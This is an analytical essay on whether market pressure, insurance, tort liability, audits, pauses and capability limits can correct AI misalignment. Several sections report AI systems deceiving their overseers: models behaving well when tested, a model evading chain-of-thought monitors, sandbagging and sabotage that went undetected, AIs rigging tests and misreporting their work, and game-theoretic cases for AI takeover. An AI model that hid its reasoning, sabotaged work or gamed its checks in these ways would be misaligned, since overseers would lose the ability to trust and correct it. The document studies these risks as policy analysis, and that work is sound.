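Insurers don't have to use these clauses. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) pointed out in April that many existing policies still cover AI losses. The insurer AIG asked for permission to exclude these losses but said it had no immediate plans to do so, according to *The coverage gap*, an article in the newsletter aicentral. But by November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

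The claims that worry insurers are mostly about everyday mistakes. *The coverage gap* describes a solar company seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary reported a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had made up. Neither case required an AI with goals of its own, so insurers' exclusions are better evidence that AI is unreliable than that it is misaligned.

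An insurance exclusion for AI might still help the market argument, because a company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes has more reason to buy a reliable system than one whose insurer will pay. But the company has to know it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, whose business sells risk evidence to insurers, says many companies don't (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally gains if insurers believe this, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

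Other insurers are trying to make money from the problem. Armilla tests a customer's AI for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, and refuses to cover some uses, including medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. If insurers charged less for safer models, customers would have a reason to choose those models even if they couldn't judge safety themselves.

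The AI insurance market is still small. Newsmax cites a Deloitte projection that global AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, which is less than a third of what Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. Discounts on premiums are therefore unlikely to influence AI developers much.

Insurers also have trouble with losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $10 million because of AI. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $200 million in a year is below 1 in 500. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year, but it has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion.

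Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that would produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers find this kind of loss the hardest to price. Such a fault would also be much more like the danger in the argument for AI catastrophe than a chatbot inventing a discount is.

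## Which alignment failures would the market leave unfixed?

Customers can make a company fix a fault in its AI if they notice the fault, suffer from it and can switch to a competitor. Critics of the market argument point to faults that customer pressure would not fix. A misaligned AI may behave well while people are watching. Its failures may hurt outsiders instead of customers, and customers sometimes like the fault. A company may also fear its rivals more than it fears losing customers, and some models have no customers.

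### Good behaviour with bad goals

Customers judge an AI by what it does. If a misaligned AI behaves well whenever people are watching, as MIRI's researchers fear, it will earn the same record as an aligned one and sell for the same price.

Suppose a developer's next model has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, a 30 per cent chance of being visibly misaligned and a 10 per cent chance of hiding its misalignment. It then completes thousands of tasks without a fault, which rules out visible misalignment. The chance that it is aligned rises to about 86 per cent (60 out of the remaining 70). This makes the model a safer purchase for everyday work, but the chance of hidden misalignment, the risk that matters most, also rises from 10 to about 14 per cent.

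A model can hide misalignment more easily if it can tell when people are testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily misaligned, and a single run doesn't establish a trend.

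Developers can look for hidden motives in a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while it works on a problem. This has become harder with OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

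OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

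OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less, hides more, or both. The evasion tests don't show that Astra hides anything on its own initiative, because the testers had mostly told it to. But they make a low number of warnings less reassuring for Astra than it would have been for Sol.

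Competition could make AI reasoning even harder to read. OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. Customers will pay for a more efficient model, but few will pay extra for reasoning they never read, so a developer that gives up efficiency to keep its model readable may lose sales.

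Defenders of the market can answer that businesses don't want agents that scheme against them, so developers have a commercial reason to look for hidden faults as well as visible ones. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra for misalignment whenever customers let the model use tools, which the company says takes significant computing power.

But the market may reward the wrong methods. One reader of the 2023 argument that society will insist on proof of safety objected that companies profit from whatever makes a system appear to do what users want. More RLHF, for example, can stop a chatbot from giving embarrassing answers but may fail on a stronger system that understands its situation and can deceive people. Companies could solve every problem that blocks a launch and wrongly conclude that their systems are safe. The reader also expected commercially funded research to be the least neglected,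 so people worried about catastrophe should concentrate on other research.

Another reader replied that governments and the public might still block a model that had fooled its buyers. That helps only if somebody has a test that a deceptive AI can't pass.

### Damage that falls on other people

An externality is harm that an activity does to people other than its buyers and sellers. One economist, who otherwise admires markets, uses the example of a bakery to explain why AI is an unusually hard case. If the bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker or move away. If it pollutes a whole city, too many people are affected to bargain, but the city's government can step in. If it pollutes the whole world, governments have to agree with one another, which they seldom do well. If the harm also arrives years after the profits, politicians can leave it to their successors.

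The risk of extinction from AI has all the features that make these remedies fail. It is global and delayed, experts disagree about whether it exists, and few politicians understand how it would come about. The profits from AI, however, are large and immediate. The economist argues that companies could keep racing towards superintelligence even if everyone involved knew the danger and would gladly give up some wealth to reduce it, because any company that stopped alone would only fall behind. He suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, although he admits that this could make them dangerously powerful.

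Extinction is only partly an externality, because it would kill the AI companies' owners too. They therefore have a motive for caution that most polluters lack, but it is far too weak. An executive might accept a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in return for a fortune. If all eight billion people face that same risk, the expected toll is eight million deaths, and almost none of the people exposed would share in the fortune.

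Lawsuits can turn some external costs into costs for the company, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If an accident has probability p and does damage H, society's expected loss is pH. The expected loss of a company worth W is only

p × min(H, W)

Suppose an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removes the danger would be worth the money to society, but the company's shareholders would lose money by paying for it.

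Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do will ignore any liability beyond their assets. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil draws the same conclusion about AI in an essay for Noema. In the example, the company would gain nothing by reducing the possible damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

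A company can also protect itself without protecting anyone else. For example, a trading firm could let an experimental AI control only a small share of its money. This limits what the firm expects to lose from a bad trade, but not what the AI might do to other people if it escaped the firm's control. In an online debate about this example, a critic replied that a trading system is unlikely to become powerful enough to transform the world. But if one did, the firm would have just as little incentive to protect other people.

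No AI company could pay for a catastrophe, but limited assets may not be the main problem for ordinary disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay for $20 billion of damage, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, but that many start-ups could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, could probably raise the money too now that investors value it at around $2 trillion. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that competition distorts companies' choices at least as much as limited assets do.

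### Can the law send the bill early?

Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names two weaknesses in American tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Victims have to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done. Weil would make developers liable even without negligence. After a smaller AI accident, a court could also add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as pulling the expected liability forward.

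In the example above, the company escapes $9 billion of society's $10 billion expected loss. Suppose its AI also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that the company can pay for. Punitive damages of $90 billion for that accident would make up the difference, since 10 per cent of $90 billion is $9 billion. If the smaller accident has only a 1 per cent chance, the damages would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the company owns. If the chance is below about 0.9 per cent, the company couldn't pay the damages. The proposal therefore works only if smaller accidents are much more likely than catastrophes, at least nine times as likely in this example.

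In the earlier *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout doubts that it would work even then. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would have to guess how closely an accident was related to a catastrophe, so companies would get a very noisy signal about what to change. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects more broadly to relying on lawsuits. Very few tort cases go to trial, so courts seldom establish the facts or set precedents that tell other companies what the law requires. He also notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others struggling to buy insurance.

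Trout prefers compulsory insurance. Ordinary insurers cover losses that are too small to matter here, so he wants the leading developers to insure catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. This insurer would not be racing to build AI, and because it would pay for every developer's accidents, it would have reason to inspect them all and to fund safety research that benefits them all. The government could charge each developer a premium based on its risk for disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

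A company pays a premium before any disaster happens, so it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt afterwards. But someone has to estimate the risk to set the premium. In the example, the premium for the uncovered $9 trillion should be $9 billion. If the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1 per cent, the right premium could be anywhere from $90 million to $90 billion.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives it the leading role because it deals directly with externalities. By February 2026 he had also proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

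Companies have also lobbied for less liability. In April, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). The bill would protect only companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It would still remove liability for the large accidents that customers have the least power to prevent.

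Proposals in Congress would instead increase developers' liability. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a Republican senator's draft from March that would make developers liable for harm from their systems and require them to guard against foreseeable damage. In late September, after the break-ins by AI agents, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports their reasons. A week later, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make suing developers easier. Liability can change what companies do now only if they expect a law like these to pass.

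### When cutting corners wins the race

A company may know how to make its AI safer and still not do it, for fear of falling behind. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a simple model of this problem, in which two companies develop AI over many rounds. In each round, they split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe company pays c for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1.

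*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the earnings per round. A safe company earns b/2 − c against a safe rival and b/(s + 1) − c against an unsafe one. An unsafe company earns sb/(s + 1) against a safe rival and b/2 against an unsafe one.

When b = 12, c = 1 and s = 2, the safe company earns 5 or 3 and the unsafe company earns 8 or 6, depending on the rival. In the model, unsafe companies also risk disaster. If this risk is 30 per cent and a disaster wipes out everything the company has earned, an unsafe company's average earnings fall to 5.6 or 4.2.

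| Company's choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Each company does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. But when both are unsafe they earn 4.2 each, and they would earn 5 each if both were safe. With these numbers, the companies face this dilemma whenever the risk of disaster is between about 17 and 37.5 per cent. At lower risks, both do better in an unsafe race than in a safe one, so neither has a reason to want a safe race. The public might still want one, because a disaster could harm outsiders, which the example leaves out. The example also leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would make speed more tempting.

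Fear of a particular rival can make the race more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an older race model that includes "enmity", a measure of how bad a developer thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A developer that thinks the two are equally bad loses little by risking the disaster to win.

People in experiments behave somewhat as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game that lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. An unsafe choice pays more in every round, but players find out only at the end whether the accumulated risk has made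 them lose everything. AI companies face much the same delay between the gain and the possible loss, though their leaders have far more at stake than the players and can talk to one another, sign agreements and ask for regulation.

In this model, the market argument is that customers will change the payoffs. If they paid a safe company an extra 1.3 per round, it would earn 6.3 against a safe rival and 4.3 against an unsafe one, and safety would be the better choice in both cases. An alignment windfall would have this effect, but customers will pay extra only for safety they can recognise.

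Trout thinks AI companies already behave this way. Customers dislike invented facts, so companies compete to eliminate them. Rare disasters don't affect sales until they happen, so he expects companies to neglect them, especially start-ups that could run out of money before one happens. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows that researchers are dissatisfied, but not that competition is to blame.

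Rivals can also copy safety research once someone has paid for it. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would save five companies $600 million each. Together they would gain $2 billion, but any company that paid for the project alone would lose $400 million.

More competition doesn't always reduce safety, though. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models what happens when developers can buy computing power more cheaply, and finds that safety can rise or fall, depending on whether the extra computing power does more for safety or for performance. In many cases in the model, a government should subsidise the less careful developer. A careful developer won't give up much safety to compete, but a careless one might take fewer risks if a subsidy helped it keep up.

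### Models that are never for sale

Companies use their most capable models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this weakens outside pressure. When a company releases a model, users report its faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. A model that stays inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, and outsiders learn about it only if the company tells them.

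Internal models can also do more damage. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The company may let a model change its code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. It can also adjust the model from day to day, so that there is no finished version to examine. If the model helps build its successor, a fault that no customer has seen could end up in a product that millions of people use.

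*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a scheming AI could use its role in research to gather resources undetected. It also expects that companies may hold back more of their best models to stay ahead of rivals. If a model became worth more as a researcher than as a product, the threat of losing customers would matter even less.

An AI company that uses its own models suffers directly if they sabotage research or damage its systems, and its engineers are better placed than most buyers to find the cause. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, and it monitors everything they do internally. The company therefore has a stronger incentive to fix alignment failures than a factory has to reduce its pollution. But its engineers, like its customers, can be deceived by good behaviour, and the company still has little financial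 reason to consider harm to outsiders.

Laws only partly fill the gap. Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that the laws in California and New York covered "extensive" internal use without defining the word, and that neither state could independently check what companies reported. A proposed federal law included no means of enforcing its rules on systems that companies never released. The European Union's rules went further and generally covered systems that companies put into service for their own use, but developers could largely decide when a model had changed enough to need another assessment.

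### Customers who want the wrong thing

A model that flatters its users can harm them and still please them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

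Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering version of an AI or one that was willing to disagree. Those who got the flattering version became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that removed the flattery could lose customers to one that kept it.

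OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed that users may turn against flattery once it becomes obvious. The participants in this experiment talked to an AI no more flattering than ordinary commercial models, so they had little reason to notice the flattery. More competition wouldn't help them, because companies would compete to give them what they preferred.

The best reply is that much of the money in AI comes from businesses, which can often measure what they get. A company that pays an AI to find mistakes in its accounts gains nothing from praise, so flattery is unlikely to spread to all of AI. The reply is weaker for managers who ask an AI whether their strategy is sound, since they may not find out for years. Flattery also matters for the risk of catastrophe, because people who trust an AI more than they should will be quicker to give it authority.

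Misuse is a harder problem for the market argument, because criminals want obedient AI too. If an AI helps its buyer attack a hospital's computers, the buyer is satisfied and the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale.

Developers do restrict such uses. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If better training can usually achieve both, a company can block criminals without driving away honest customers. But it still needs a reason to block them, and that will mostly be fear of lawsuits, governments and bad publicity.

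### Auditors, reputation and staff

Auditors can check things customers never see, including internal models and whether a company rushed its safety tests. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described a draft law that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce. The department could ask a federal judge to stop a model that threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but only if the danger was near-term and came from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

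Such a law would deal well with internal deployment and make it harder to cut corners in secret. It would do less about hidden misalignment, because auditors have no reliable test for that either. A judge who needs proof of a foreseeable, near-term danger might not find it if the model behaves well. Senators were discussing government auditors in September, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that any such measure was unlikely to pass because President Trump thought existing powers were enough.

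Customers can rely on a company's reputation when they lack other information. If one company's AI caused a famous disaster, its customers might leave for good. Trout points out that the whole industry would probably suffer too, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. This shared risk gives the leading companies reason to police one another, but it also weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because another company's carelessness can damage a careful developer's reputation. And customers can only punish a company after an accident, which is too late if the accident is a catastrophe.

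Employees may be the best check on models that companies never release, because they work with those models every day. They can warn the public, refuse to work on a project or resign. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Reuters reported that his statement added to the alarm in Washington while the Senate was negotiating. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's.

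But a worried researcher can reason that quitting would achieve little, because the company would hire someone almost as good. If everyone reasons this way, nobody quits. Staff pressure works best when many people act together, and it can't expose a fault that the staff haven't found.

### Can visible failures teach developers to fix hidden ones?

All these remedies are weakest against hidden misalignment. The best hope is that developers can learn about it from the misalignment they do see, such as when an AI rigs its tests, misreports its work or goes beyond its instructions. If they find out what in its training caused this and change it, they may also remove hidden faults with the same cause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the text it first learned from to the way the company graded its later work. Such changes could correct underlying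 faults that a filter for bad answers would leave in place.

The same pressure could instead teach an AI to hide its cheating. If training punishes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by getting caught less. Weil acknowledges that his own proposal has a similar problem, because companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about catastrophes. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on an elasticity. This elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI, is roughly the percentage by which the risk of catastrophe falls when a company reduces the smaller harm by one per cent.

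Researchers could begin to measure it with an experiment. One team would train several models to pursue a secret goal. A second team, which didn't know the goal, would fix the models' visible faults with the methods companies normally use. Suppose the models misbehaved openly in 10 per cent of tasks at the start, and pursued the secret goal in 4 per cent of situations where nobody seemed to be watching. If the repairs reduced open misbehaviour to 1 per cent and secret misbehaviour to about 0.4 per cent, fixing visible faults would have reduced hidden ones by about the same proportion. If secret misbehaviour stayed at 4 per cent, the repairs would have improved only what customers see. If it rose, the repairs would have made the models more dangerous even though they had become easier to sell.

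A goal that researchers have planted may be easier or harder to remove than one that forms by itself, so ordinary models need to be tested too. Developers could compare how a model behaves in tests it recognises and in tasks it believes are real, before and after each repair. If its behaviour improved only in the tests it recognised, that would be strong evidence against the hopeful view. Developers could also check whether a repair that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and whether what they find inside the network matches what the model does.

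The results so far fit both views. Astra drew fewer warnings than Sol, as one would expect if OpenAI's repairs went deep, but it was also harder to monitor. Its shelved successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive in OpenAI's tests, even though the company could use everything it had learned from Astra. OpenAI caught that deception, so it was not fully hidden. No experiment can safely include an AI that could take over, so even if the repairs worked on every model tested, developers would still have to guess whether they would work on such an AI.

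## What other routes need no prior solution to alignment, and how do the chances add up?

Customers can't reject a system for faults they never see, so people who expect AI to go well often have other reasons too. Some expect progress to be slow enough for people to find and fix mistakes. Others think AIs with the wrong goals would still have reasons to cooperate with people, keep one another in check or stop improving themselves. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders also began to call for deliberate limits on how capable AI becomes.

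### Enough time to correct mistakes

If AI improves gradually, each model is only a little more capable than the last. Its faults will probably resemble ones that developers have already seen, and people will probably survive them. Developers then need a method that works on the next model, and time to adapt it for the model after that, rather than a method that works on a superintelligence at the first attempt. Gradual progress was one of Shah's main reasons for optimism in 2019.

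But gradual progress may never expose hidden misalignment. More time helps with this problem only if researchers use it to learn how to identify an AI's goals.

Progress also shows few signs of being slow, so anyone who wants it to be slow may have to slow it deliberately. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mint's *Explained*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and that capability might then improve faster than monitoring and safety.

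Amodei announced some steps in this direction on 30 November, in an essay he presented as the second part of his September call for a slowdown (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covers both). Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

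Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise far too weak. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, as he supposes, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would lose less time than this because they could continue their research with the previous model.

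Outsiders also have no way to check a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. A legal waiting period with outside inspectors would be easier to trust, but Congress has not passed one.

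### Trade with AIs that want other things

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks people and AIs could get along without sharing values. An AI might do what someone wants because it cares about the same things, or because it gets something in return. Barnett imagines hiring an AI that only wants paperclips. It does its job and spends its wages on paperclips, and both sides are better off. Such an AI tries to do what its employer intends, but only while the deal suits it.

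Barnett argues that if AIs could own property and sell their work, they would have little reason to seize power. A takeover could fail, and planning one is risky because each new ally might reveal the plot. A very capable AI could earn a very high income instead. People would start out owning most of the capital, so they could live comfortably on their investments and government welfare.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that unless the law changes first, people and misaligned AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would be safest if it disabled the other first, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be harmed would help much. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, because those rights allow a long series of small, profitable trades,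 and whichever side attacked would lose all future trades.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and peaceful trade is worth 40. The AI does better by trading as long as its chance of taking over is below 40 per cent. If the value of trade falls to 20, the AI does better by attacking once its chance is above 20 per cent. A more capable AI could both gain less from trade, because it would need people less, and be more likely to defeat them.

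Critics therefore focus on what people would have left to offer. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $1, no employer will pay a person much more than that. Barnett answers that people would live on their property instead of their wages, but property is secure only if someone enforces the owner's rights. Human courts could do little to enforce those rights against an AI that controlled robot workers and soldiers.

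Barnett thinks AIs would want to protect property rights out of self-interest, because each generation of AI will become obsolete and so would not want to set a precedent for robbing the old and weak. This is a real incentive, but AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while breaking treaties with the people who already lived there. Barnett accepts that AIs may need to absorb some human norms and a preference for compromise, so his route still requires some success in shaping what AIs want.

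According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, takes the opposite approach and recommends "neutralization" of AIs, which means removing any features that could support a claim to rights. Mowshowitz objects that this would make AI less capable and less aligned, and would turn AIs and people into adversaries. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on avoiding an adversarial relationship.

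### Many AIs that keep one another in check

Rival AIs might prevent one another from taking over even if none of them is aligned. Yudkowsky set up a betting market on Manifold called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. In the comments, a user called Max More expects a balance between humans with AI on one side and other AIs on the other, and suggests that the future may not be a battle between humans and AI.

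A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland, a weaker neighbour, partly to preserve the balance of power among themselves.

Whether a weak group has any influence depends on how strong everyone else is. Suppose people have 10 per cent of all power, and any coalition with more than half gets its way.

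| Division of the other 90 per cent | What a coalition needs to win | Do people matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs with 45 per cent each | Both AIs, or one AI and people | Yes, as much as either AI |
| Three AIs with 30 per cent each | Any two AIs | No |
| Four AIs with 22.5 per cent each | Three AIs, or two AIs and people | Yes |

More competitors don't automatically make people safer. In the middle row, people have the same 10 per cent as in the other two, but no coalition ever needs them. Nobody is likely to control the division of power precisely enough to ensure that coalitions need people. If people control some of the AIs, their position is much stronger, but then they need a way to make those AIs loyal.

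### AIs that decline to build successors they can't align

A misaligned AI that could design a more capable successor would face the same problem people face now. Its successor might have different goals and might replace it. An AI that understood this problem and couldn't solve it might refuse to build the successor, or might work honestly with people on a solution acceptable to both sides. One Manifold user suggests that beyond a certain level of strategic ability, no agent would knowingly build a successor that would destroy everything the agent valued, and adds that many humans have already reached that level.

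But human behavior also weakens this argument. Many AI researchers believe their work could end in catastrophe and continue anyway, often because they expect someone else to do it if they stop. AIs built by rival companies could reason the same way. Even without a rival, an AI's refusal might achieve little, since its developer could retrain it or use another model.

The AI might also solve alignment for itself, perhaps because it understands its own network better than people do. It could then build a successor that shares its goals, as in Ord's warning about AIs that corrupt later systems. People would be safer if alignment were too hard for AI as well as for them. This route therefore requires an AI that recognises the danger before it can avoid it, that tells people the truth, and that people have reason to believe.

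### Deliberate limits on capability

If intelligence has no natural limit low enough to protect people, governments and companies could try to impose one. Newton reports that the speakers who raised this idea in October gave few details, but he suggests several forms it could take. Rules could restrict the use of leading models for AI research, cap the computing power a system may use or the number of copies it may run, or stop companies from releasing models above a certain level of capability. A limit on releases would not restrict what a company does with a model internally.

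OpenAI's leaders made more concrete proposals in November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote on X that these limits could rise as safety measures improve "and as human capabilities grow", according to Landymore. Pachocki had already suggested how the industry could measure capability for this purpose. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity is

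−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, and lower is better. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assign to the correct token rose from about 37 to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where this probability is about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they can monitor AI much better, for example by finding a replacement for reading its chain of thought.

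This limit would give alignment researchers more time, but it would not replace their work. Its measure would include gains from both more chips and better algorithms, whether humans or AIs did the research. A limit on computing power alone would miss the gains from better algorithms.

Mint reports that Pachocki acknowledges several problems, including that chain-of-thought reasoning made AI far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would therefore not have stopped GPT-5.2, despite the progress in between.

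Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better on this measure. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total −ln p of 910 over the whole text. The model that divides the text into 1,300 tokens scores 0.70, while the one that divides it into 1,820 scores 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a set of test texts that none of their models had learned from.

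The hardest problem is deciding where to set the limit. Part of the score is irreducible error, because nobody can predict every word that somebody else will write, and researchers don't know how large that part is. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the irreducible part is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

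Even with a perfect measure, a limit would need to be enforced. Newton writes that no single company or country can impose one, that nobody yet has the means to enforce one, and that the current American government opposes the idea. A company that secretly broke the limit could gain a large lead, and the temptation to do so would grow as more companies obeyed it. Mowshowitz expects strong pressure to hand control to superintelligence once it exists, even if it is aligned. A limit would have to withstand pressure from customers and governments that wanted more from AI, as well as from developers that wanted to sell it to them.

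### Bets on why AI might go well

In Yudkowsky's market on Manifold, people bet on the reason for a good outcome, assuming one occurs. The table shows some of the prices in February 2026, with the reasons in simpler words.

| Reason for an okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| A simple method works, such as training AI on human text and rewarding kindness | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for safe experiments | 18% |
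| Something good that no other option describes | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work succeeds in the time available | 9% |
| AI does the alignment research for people | 9% |
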